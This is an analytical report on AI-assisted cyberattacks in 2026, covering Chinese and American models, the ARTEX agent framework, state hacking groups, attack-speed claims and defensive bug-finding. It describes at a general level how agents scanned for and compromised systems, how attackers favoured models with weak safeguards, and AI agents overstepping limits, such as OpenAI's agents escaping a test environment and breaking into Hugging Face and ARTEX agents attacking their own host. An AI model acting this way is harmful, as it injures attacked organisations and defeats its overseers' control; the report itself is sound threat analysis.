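A better framework would also help American models, so it would narrow the gap only if Chinese models gained more. Iozzo's results suggest that they do when finding bugs. There is less evidence for long attacks, where GLM-5.2 was weakest, although a framework that keeps track of a plan might help there too. CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly, using the developer's recommended settings and reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores to check its own setup. The true lag is probably somewhat shorter than the government estimates, but the difference between none and 20 successful exploits out of 41 is hard to explain by the framework alone.

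The government tests also exaggerate the American advantage because CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, safeguards stopped American models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A weaker Chinese model may therefore be more capable in practice for someone without special access. Copying may also help explain the uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot could have copied general skills from American models but not exploit-writing, which their safeguards block.

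Most ranges have no defenders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be on a guarded network but does not obviously favour one country's models. The December test offers some evidence for both points. Mythos 5 had consistently taken over AISI's older corporate network, but it succeeded in only two of ten attempts on Doing Life, which had basic protections. The networks also differed in other ways, so the protections may not account for the whole drop. K3.1 Pro coped with the protections at least as well as Mythos 5 did.

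Hidden ability therefore matters more for estimating how far China is behind, while the missing defenders matter more for estimating how many real break-ins would succeed. The missing defenders leave the greater uncertainty. Better frameworks might shorten an already short lag by a month or two, but antivirus software and sensible settings may have turned a nearly certain break-in into one that usually failed. No published test has yet put a leading Chinese model against a team of people watching for it.

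## June to November 2026: attacks run with Chinese models and tools

In the real intrusions investigators examined, attackers mostly used DeepSeek's models, which are cheap and seldom refuse requests, although other Chinese models did better in government tests. By the autumn many attackers were using ARTEX, an agent framework by a Chinese developer. Its users ranged from thieves to Chinese and North Korean state groups. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

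### Chinese state groups and DeepSeek

In August, Bloomberg reported a claim by TeamT5, a Taiwanese threat-intelligence firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. According to NDTV's reprint of the story, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the groups used DeepSeek and other open models for routine work and to develop malware. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs that showed government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, wrote exploit code with it, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5 thought was probably DeepSeek.

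The scripts and logs are good evidence that these groups use AI. The doubling is harder to assess, because the article gives neither the number of attacks nor the period. New orders or more staff could also explain an increase, and TeamT5 may have noticed more attacks because automated ones are easier to detect. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a count by Taiwan's National Security Bureau of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, about 10% more than in 2024. That count doesn't settle the question, because it probably consists largely of automated probes, which TeamT5 was not counting.

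Chinese groups could also work on a large scale before they had AI agents. On 26 August the US Justice Department seized the domains behind QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a network for relaying traffic. A contractor group active since 2018 had built both, and its employer's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Lee describes QScan as industrialised reconnaissance that human engineers achieved without AI agents. A rise in scanning alone would therefore be weak evidence of what AI had added.

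Some Chinese hackers still used American models. TeamT5 found that a group it calls Slime22 used Claude Code to move through the network of a Taiwanese technology company after breaking in. CyCraft, another security firm, found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese startup of about ten people that sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). During an attack on a Western think tank, the startup asked ChatGPT for help with a program to decrypt a stolen database of Signal messages. At least four hacking groups bought its products. One customer's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

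### An agent that found targets but did not get in

A Chinese-speaking attacker connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and sent it tasks through the messaging app Telegram. While carrying out one of these tasks, the agent accidentally exposed the attacker's entire working directory on the internet. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, used the target lists, scripts and session logs in the directory to reconstruct what the agent had done on 7 May 2026.

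Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task. The agent first looked for systems with a recently published flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but only one was running a vulnerable version, and that one lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent then compared ten other families of software and chose a workflow program with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the configuration the second exploit needed. The recovered session ends there, without a break-in.

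The operator had more success working by hand. Using conventional scanners and scripts, he stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He also spent several days targeting a Malaysian government body. Across the manual and automated work, he tried to exploit more than 460 targets.

People therefore directed every confirmed intrusion, but AI may have helped prepare them. The operator had given OpenAI's coding agent access to the directories where he developed exploits, and no logs of those sessions survive. He also deleted a list of targets, so Unit 42 may not know about every successful intrusion.

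Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly, since it would have got into a more loosely configured target. That is plausible, because the agent had sampled less than half a percent of the exposed Chinese installations and a longer run might have found an easier one. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, which seems high for a search that probed about forty addresses. The session does show that the agent could drop an unpromising target and look for a better one without being told to.

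This was probably not a state operation. Unit 42 traced the activity to an opportunistic operator in Zhuhai who describes himself as a security researcher, and the agent had been attacking systems inside China.

### The July intrusion in Taiwan

On 12 August the Israeli company Dream, which sells AI and cyber defence to governments, described an attack in which AI agents broke into government systems. Over four days in early July, up to eight agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The attack tool combined two open-source agent frameworks.

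Dream did not name the country. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed an intrusion by AI agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the ministry's monitors had noticed unusual activity in July. According to Lee, the ministry did not say who was responsible and reported no disruption.

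The ministry's statement makes it fairly certain that the attack happened, but the details are less certain. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says the ministry confirmed the figures for systems, accounts and records, but they match Dream's own and may have come from the company. The claim about autonomy also rests on Dream's analysis. Dream called the attack near-autonomous, which some headlines changed to "fully autonomous". Its chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, said he had never seen this level of autonomy directed at a government. Becker used to run cyber operations for Israeli military intelligence, so his opinion carries some weight, but his company has a product to sell.

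The link to China is weaker still. Messages connected with the tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan. This suggests an operator from the mainland but does not link them to the government. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that Dream did not attribute the attack to any particular group. Dream also could not identify the model, so the case may not involve a Chinese one.

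### The rise and removal of ARTEX

ARTEX is a ready-made agent system of this kind. A Chinese cybersecurity engineer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 (August in some press reports) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a set of specialised agents breaks it into steps and carries them out, from reconnaissance to copying out data. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses.

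Between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked ARTEX within ten weeks, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The FBI says criminals were using it by August. On 8 October, after reports of attacks, the developer announced that he would release no more public versions and took the code down. According to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), he said he had written ARTEX for research and for companies testing their own systems, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

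The removal came too late to have much effect, because other programmers had already copied and adapted the code. A commercial version, ARTEX PRO, was also available. In early November the internet-scanning firm Censys found more than 1,600 publicly exposed ARTEX consoles, the control pages from which operators direct the agents. This count is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because some consoles may belong to legitimate testers or curious programmers, and careful attackers would hide theirs behind firewalls, where Censys could not see them.

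### Banks in South Korea, backups at ConnectWise

ARTEX's first widely reported victims were financial institutions in South Korea, where attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that similar attacks hit Japanese firms and that the attacks became a national scandal in both countries. The FBI describes the South Korean attacks as financially motivated. The security company CrowdStrike attributed them to an "unknown threat actor", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman denied any knowledge of them. Anyone in any country could download ARTEX, so its Chinese origin doesn't show who used it.

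The ConnectWise case has a firmer link to a state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise is an American company whose software helps other firms run their computers, and its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. In October, attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to enter customers' systems, where the backup application already had extensive permissions.

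Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since at least September against hundreds of organisations, including defence companies, governments and chip makers. Just before the ConnectWise attack, the group spent four days guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) gives the peak rate as 2,900 failures a minute, but the average over the four days was only about 26. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a message that the account was locked, so most of the effort was wasted.

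The group targeted ConnectWise the next day. In some customers' systems, the agents explored the directory of users, changed an application's credentials so that they could return, and altered privileged roles. ConnectWise shut the service down that weekend. Microsoft found that most attempts in the wider campaign since September had failed, but that Storm-0940 had gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", in some cases less than three hours after first targeting them.

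It is unclear how much of this the AI did by itself. Huntress, a security firm with its own data on the attack, found it consistent with "scripted tooling, steered by an operator" (*AI, Scripts, Operator*). An ordinary script can also try thousands of passwords a minute. The agents may have been more useful after the break-in, when they had to deal with settings that differed from customer to customer, but Microsoft has not published a comparison with conventional tools.

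Microsoft tied the break-in to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise had published matched addresses in Microsoft's own investigation. That is reasonable evidence, although Chinese groups can share relay networks, so one address may point to more than one group. The matching addresses do not prove Microsoft's separate judgement that Storm-0940 serves the Chinese state.

### What happened at 2,250 tenants

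In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. The word "reach" is ambiguous, and Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised. It also warned that even a successful sign-in did not prove that the group had seen or stolen anything. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* took the number to mean attempted sign-ins.

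The FBI's alert of 13 November instead described a compromise that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026), published in Newsweek four days later, repeated that version. By 19 November the alert's text had changed to "attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", as reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI appears to have corrected itself, and the later wording fits Microsoft's account better. The number of tenants the group actually entered remains unpublished.

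### Who uses ARTEX

On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework to speed up work they were already doing. Amazon had reported on other groups two weeks earlier. The state groups and the criminals use the framework for different purposes.

| User | Affiliation | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Aligned with the Chinese state, according to Microsoft | ConnectWise and attacks on hundreds of other organisations |
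| Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon | Chinese state, according to Microsoft | Reconnaissance, attacks on passwords and web applications |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | North Korean state, according to Microsoft | The same kinds of work |
| Storm-3358 | Criminal, according to Microsoft | Financial companies, since October |
| Several groups with links to China | Amazon describes cybercrime, not state operations | Theft of AI credentials, fraud against cryptocurrency exchanges |
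| Attacker of South Korean finance | Unknown to CrowdStrike, financially motivated according to the FBI | Theft of about 67,000 people's data |

Salt Typhoon is the best known of these. American agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Storm-3358 appears in an earlier Microsoft post, *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Like the South Korean attacker, Storm-3358 is interested in finance, but a shared tool and type of target are not enough to identify them as one group.

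The groups that Amazon studied stole keys that give paid access to AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more keys. Another campaign used live deepfakes to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon sells cloud computing and access to AI models, so it had a direct interest in stopping the theft of these keys. It called the groups "Chinese-nexus", a term that can cover anything from an intelligence service to a gang whose members are in China.

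American intelligence agencies may be among the victims. In late November, the New York Times and Nextgov reported that attackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) said that attackers using ARTEX and other frameworks had been targeting government and law enforcement since at least October, but it did not name a state. After a series of outages hit American banks, airports and email in mid-November, an FBI official said that ARTEX did not appear to be connected with them, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

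Attribution may become harder as more groups adopt such tools. Analysts often link intrusions by the distinctive malware that a group reuses, but they can't use a framework that both Salt Typhoon and a gang of thieves can download to tell the two apart. AI can also make malware a less reliable clue by making new malware easier to produce. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security firm Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware and had seven families of remote-access tools. If a group can replace its tools that easily, investigators will have to rely more on its infrastructure, targets and working habits.

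### Why attackers choose cheap models

ARTEX works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as with Chinese ones. But Chinese models were the most common on the attacker-controlled installations that researchers examined, and DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models dominated. The FBI says this is because the models are capable enough, cost relatively little, and showed no visible safeguards against this sort of work. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, likewise told Bloomberg that hackers would like to use Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get around.

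Cost matters because ARTEX is useful mainly for attacking many targets at once. In AISI's summer tests, a full-length run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about one-seventieth as much as one with Anthropic's Opus. V4-Pro did worse on long attacks, but an attacker looking for weak passwords and neglected web pages does not need a model that can take over a well-defended network. TeamT5 had not seen any incidents involving Kimi K3, a much stronger Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run.

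The FBI does not say what share of the installations used DeepSeek, and researchers are more likely to see those run by careless operators. A disciplined intelligence service might use a better model and never appear in the sample. Price also matters less to thieves who use stolen keys. Even so, TeamT5, Unit 42 and the research behind the FBI's alert all point to DeepSeek, and their evidence comes from different attackers.

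The four-to-seven-month gap between Chinese and American models compares the best models on each side, but most of the attackers in these cases were using models well behind both. Their attacks would probably have been possible months earlier if someone had built the framework. The gap matters more for attacks on well-defended targets, where a weaker model would fail.

Many of these attackers did not run the models themselves. The operator in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could in principle have seen his requests and closed his account, as OpenAI did with an account it believes was his. Lee points out that Chinese AI companies do not publish reports on criminal use of their models, and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. If DeepSeek policed its service more strictly, attackers would lose their easiest option, but they could still run its open-weight models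 elsewhere.

### How much skill an attacker needs

According to the FBI's alert, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" conduct complex attacks on many targets at once. Laboratory evidence gives this some support. In a trial using hacking puzzles and the chatbots of 2025, RAND found no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance. In April 2026, RAND tried the same puzzles with Claude Code, which solved each in under an hour and all of them for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and the person in charge had to do little more than deal with unresponsive processes.

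RAND's own researchers ran the second test, so it does not show how a new group of novices would have fared. RAND acknowledges that installing and running such an agent is still daunting for some people, though chatbots can help with that too. The puzzles also had no defenders and always had a solution, whereas the agent in Zhuhai spent its session on systems that turned out not to be exploitable. RAND did find that a model could pick up where a different model had left off on a target. If that advantage carries over to real networks, a half-repaired system could be quicker and cheaper to attack a second time.

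The known cases offer little evidence of successful novices. Five of Microsoft's six groups belong to a state or are aligned with one, and Storm-0940 had been breaking into networks for five years. The operator in Zhuhai had security skills, and his confirmed successes came from manual work. The South Korean attacker could be a novice, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker. The 1,600 exposed consoles may indicate many inexperienced users, since leaving a console in public view is a beginner's mistake. But in the Zhuhai case, an agent made a similar mistake while working for an expert.

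It is safer to conclude that ARTEX lets a small group do more. A novice may now manage some attacks that once required training, particularly against neglected systems. An experienced team gains at least as much, because it can choose worthwhile targets and recognise when the agent has gone wrong. The FBI notes that the framework's traffic is noisy, and security software at one victim blocked its attempts to reach the servers that control the network.

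### North Korea, Russia and Iran

North Korean groups use AI mainly to deceive people, and humans still direct their operations. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) rates each group's adoption on a four-stage scale. Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet are at the top stage, where AI is part of the whole workflow. Four groups, including the two that have begun to use ARTEX, are one stage lower, and one is at the second stage. Microsoft found no group that was still only experimenting, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026).

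Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for an invented blockchain-intelligence company between 8 and 12 June, then did the same with two more front companies. Each had its own websites, social media profiles and knowledge of the industry. Microsoft also found more than 100 PDF files that Onyx Sleet had prepared in August and September to lure particular targets. Microsoft inferred that an AI system had produced them because their timestamps showed dozens appearing within minutes. The inference is reasonable, but the timestamps do not show whether the lures worked better than handwritten ones.

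Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that another North Korean group, Kimsuky, had experimented with models running on its own machines. No AI company sees the requests sent to such models, so investigators learn of their use only when they recover a group's files or study its attacks.

This may be one reason why so little is public about Russia and Iran. None of the six groups on Microsoft's ARTEX list comes from either country. Their services may still be using AI in attacks, since in 2025 Russian malware was already querying the Chinese model Qwen in Ukraine and an Iranian group was developing malware with Gemini. TrendAI (2026), the business division of the security company Trend Micro, saw states use AI in more stages of an intrusion in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. Its most specific findings again concern China. TrendAI's *2026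 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes China-aligned groups using generative AI to improve exploits and build malware.

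## November 2026: whether AI systems hack faster than human operators

By November 2026, American officials and security companies were regularly describing AI attacks as faster than human ones. In its alert on ARTEX, the FBI wrote that attackers use it to automate intrusions "at machine speed". After the attack on ConnectWise's customers, Microsoft wrote that agents are "not constrained by factors affecting humans", because they can work at night and at weekends and try several ways in at once. In *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Burke (2026) quotes Dustin Bolander, whose company CyberDrain sells software for managing Microsoft 365, as saying that hackers with AI were "moving 1,000 times faster".

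Bolander gave no measurement. Microsoft had records of sign-in attempts, and the FBI gave a time for some intrusions, but neither compared these with people doing the same job. "Faster" can also mean at least four things:

1. more actions per second;
2. less time to solve one task;
3. less time from first targeting a victim to gaining control;
4. more targets attacked at once.

An attacker that sends requests much faster than another may not break in any sooner. A program that makes thousands of requests a minute may still take a week to get in, or never get in.

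### Claims about Chinese and American models

Few of these statements are specifically about Chinese models. The FBI did not tie its fastest cases to any particular model. The most direct claim about one is Unit 42's doubtful estimate that an agent running on DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes.

The better timings come from American models. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, American intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even GTG-1002, a Chinese state group whose request rate Anthropic claimed people could not match, used an American model, Claude.

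A Chinese model is probably about as quick as an American one on tasks that both can do, because speed depends mostly on the computers running the model and the number of steps it takes. This is an inference, since the British and American government comparisons described earlier ranked the models by what they could achieve, and in AISI's case by cost, but not by speed.

### Actions per second

Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise attack, made about 48 sign-in attempts a second at its peak, which is faster than any person could. But at that rate it could have finished its four days of password guessing in less than an hour. Even on 11 October, when Greig reports more than 111,000 failed attempts, it averaged only 77 a minute.

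The Hugging Face intrusion in July was much slower. OpenAI's agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions over four days, an average of one every 20 seconds, according to Connectus' *Beware the hacker that doesn’t sleep, and isn’t human*. A skilled person could keep up that pace for an hour or two but not for four days without sleep, and would also need time to read each result.

AI systems easily beat people on this measure, but so do ordinary scripts. A high rate doesn't show that an AI is doing the work or that the work is making progress.

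### Time to solve one task

In AISI tests reported on 30 April, GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes 22 seconds, according to DigitalToday, a South Korean news outlet. AISI estimated that a human expert could need about 12 hours, which would make the model about 70 times faster.

The 12-hour figure is an estimate, but only a large error would change the conclusion. If an expert needed only three hours, the model would still have been 17 times faster.

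The time for a solved task doesn't include failed attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 71% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks. If it had the same chance on this task and each failure wasted an hour, it would fail 0.4 times on average before succeeding, which would add 24 minutes. It would then take about 34 minutes on average to solve the task, and would still be some 20 times faster than the expert.

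This is only one task, though, and it probably favors AI. On METR's tasks, which are mainly software work, agents are typically several times faster than people, not 70 times. Models also have no speed advantage on tasks they cannot solve. With those limits, there is strong evidence on this measure that AI is faster. When a model can solve a well-defined technical problem, it usually does so much sooner than an expert would.

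### The FBI's three hours

An attacker cares more about the whole intrusion than about one problem within it. The most often quoted figure for how long an intrusion takes comes from the FBI, which wrote that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access means control of an account with administrator powers, such as changing other users' permissions.

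The FBI does not seem to have timed these intrusions itself. It cites the same reference for the three-hour figure as for the ConnectWise compromise, and Microsoft had published a matching figure for Storm-0940 three weeks earlier. The two figures probably come from one finding, so they should not count as independent evidence.

The wording changed as the three-hour figure spread. In Greig's account of Microsoft's report, the group managed this speed "in multiple instances", while the FBI wrote "some intrusions". Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*, wrote "often". None of them gives a number of cases. Microsoft also acknowledged that most of the group's targeting had failed. The figure therefore describes some of the quickest successes rather than an average, and a typical success may have taken much longer.

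The timing also restarts with each new target, so it leaves out the time Storm-0940 lost elsewhere, such as the four days of failed password guessing just before it turned to ConnectWise. Microsoft's later report on ARTEX mentions cases in which attackers gained privileged access within minutes, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*. Those cases would be faster still, but without a count they have the same weakness.

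### Breakout times and other human comparisons

Human intruders can also be quick. Security companies usually measure their speed by breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first foothold and first move to another machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

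The 29-minute breakout time and the FBI's three-hour interval cover different parts of an attack, so they don't show that people are six times faster than ARTEX. Breakout time runs from when the intruder gets in until they reach a second machine, which they can do without an administrator's powers. The FBI's interval includes finding a way in and ends when the intruder gains those powers. If an attacker picks a target at noon, gets in at 2.00, reaches a second machine at 2.20 and takes over an administrator's account at 2.50, the breakout time is 20 minutes and the FBI's interval is 2 hours 50 minutes.

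Some intrusions have no breakout time. Storm-0940 worked largely in cloud accounts, where an intruder can gain wide powers without moving from one machine to another. CrowdStrike's average also reflects automation as well as manual work. Criminals use scripts, some already used AI in 2025, and a 27-second breakout was almost certainly automated.

Unit 42 investigated a ransomware intrusion in which one person used frontier models and a set of agents for everything from reconnaissance to extortion. Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026), which summarises The Register's story, reports that the attack took under ten hours and that Unit 42 would expect a human crew to need about two weeks. The attacker also left the victim an eighty-page audit of its security.

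Among conventional attackers, the ransomware group Storm-1175 goes from initial access to encrypting the victim's files within a few days, or in 24 hours at its fastest, according to Particle News's summary of Microsoft's findings. In a conventional intrusion described by The DFIR Report, the attacker moved to other machines on the second and third days.

| Attack | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
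|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, with ARTEX | First targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases |
| Ransomware case, one person with AI agents | Reconnaissance | Extortion | Under 10 hours |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Control of one machine | Administrative control of several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| Storm-1175, conventional ransomware | Initial access | Encryption | A few days, 24 hours at fastest |
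| Conventional case in The DFIR Report | Initial access | Other machines | Second day |
| Criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike's average | First foothold | Second machine | 29 minutes |

How much faster the AI-assisted ransomware attack was depends heavily on the human comparison. Two weeks is 336 hours, which would make the attack at least 34 times faster. But a human crew does not work around the clock, and if the two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, the saving in labour is about eightfold. Against Storm-1175's fastest attack, the ten hours is only 2.4 times faster, although the timing of that group's attack starts at a later stage. The two weeks is Unit 42's own benchmark, not a timing of people attacking the same victim. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection against such attacks.

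AI agents probably make a whole intrusion faster, perhaps several times faster when things go well. But the published cases do not show that the fastest attacks with AI agents are faster than the fastest ones without them. A fair test would give a human team and an AI system the same network, starting access and goal, and would count the failures.

### Senator Warner's statement about Mythos

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that it took hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command.

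An American official gave a more limited account twelve days later. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

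According to the official, Mythos quickly found flaws in systems that the government guards closely. But finding a flaw is only one step of an intrusion, and the official's account doesn't include a time for a whole intrusion. "Certain vulnerabilities" is also a much narrower claim than "almost all" classified systems.

The official's version is more precise and fits what other users found, but it may not be the whole story. The official spoke anonymously, and the government has reason to play down weaknesses in its classified networks. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner may have accurately relayed a fuller briefing, or he may have confused finding flaws with exploiting them.

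In either case, the statement is about an American model in an authorised test. It is not evidence that a Chinese model has entered American classified systems or could do so in hours.

### What slows AI attackers

A model that solves a task 70 times faster does not make an intrusion 70 times faster, because people still do part of the work. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

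1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of a job that would take people 100 hours, and works 70 times faster than they do, it spends about 1.3 hours on its share and people spend ten hours on the rest. The whole job is then done about nine times faster. If people keep 20% of the work, it is done less than five times faster. Once AI is this fast, a quicker model helps very little unless people also hand over more of the job.

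Human operators still spend some time checking the model's results, as GTG-1002's operators did. A false finding wastes more time in a long attack, because the agent may spend hours building on it.

Agents can also pursue the wrong target. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) tested ARTEX with GLM-5.3 on the website of his own security company, Baldur. The agents soon began to consider other companies that resembled the target, and after Joensen planted a decoy, they attacked the machine they were running on. This was a single test by someone who had set a trap and who sells security testing, but it shows that an agent can work for a long time without getting closer to its goal.

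On long tasks, some models stop making progress, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulated corporate attack. A stalled attempt has no finishing time, so statistics based on successful attempts exclude it and make the attacker look faster than it is.

The risk of detection can also limit how fast attackers work. ARTEX's traffic may set off alarms, though the FBI warns that the attack may be over before defenders can organise a response. A thief may accept that risk, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has more to lose from an alarm than from a slow start, and may deliberately make the agents work slowly.

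### Targets attacked at once

For an intelligence service, the number of targets it can attack at once matters more than the speed of any single attack. If AI agents need two days for an intrusion that a human team could finish in one, but can work on thirty targets in parallel, they complete thirty intrusions in the time the team completes two.

There is good evidence that attackers now try this. Storm-0940 targeted hundreds of organisations within about two months, and the FBI says AI agents let small groups run simultaneous campaigns on a scale they could not manage before. Check Point, which sells security products, was able to see into the attackers' own control pages. It found in *Inside ARTEX* (2026) that attackers could set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement.

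The number of successes is less clear. Burke reports that Huntress's data on the ConnectWise attack showed sign-in activity at more than 1,000 tenants, and that more than 300 of the attempts appeared to succeed. But a Huntress analyst cautioned that in some of those cases the ConnectWise application was not present, so an apparent success did not always give the attackers access. AI also does not fully explain the scale of the attack, because a simple script could have tried the stolen credentials at every customer in turn.

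Attackers could already scan huge numbers of machines before they had AI agents. The work after a break-in was harder to scale, because a person had to explore an unfamiliar network and decide what to do next. Agents can now do much of this work in many networks at once, which is an advantage over a human team of the same size.

Human approval still limits the pace of hacking where operators insist on it. In Anthropic's two timed examples from the GTG-1002 campaign, approvals took a total of 7 to 30 minutes per target. At that rate, one operator could handle 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day, and fewer once other decisions are included. An operator who stops approving each step can handle many more, but with more mistakes and more alarms.

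## Defence through 2026: whether finding, fixing and detecting keep pace

In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI models could defeat prevailing security methods within months and urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt. But no one was defending that network, whereas real networks have people who repair software and look for intruders.

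Defenders have to find flaws before attackers do, fix them on every machine that runs the software, and notice intruders before they reach their goal. Doing one of these well does not guarantee the others. Even if a company finds a flaw in its product first, attackers can still use it against any customer who has not installed the fix. An organisation that patches slowly may still save its data by catching the intruder early.

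### Finding flaws

Defenders have done best at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes the first six weeks in which selected partners used Mythos Preview on their own software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

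Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms checked many of the results, which makes them more informative than the partners' total of 10,000 serious flaws.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 |
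| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 9% of the checked flaws were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious ones. That number would be too high if the firms checked the most convincing reports first. The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent unchecked at the maintainers' request.

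One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, so a fake bank site would have looked real. The maintainers have since patched it.

OpenAI's models have also found serious flaws. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices during a test by Irregular. According to Willison (2026), the developers of Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages, credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in a single release. OpenAI's agents had exploited at least one flaw in that program to escape from a test environment.

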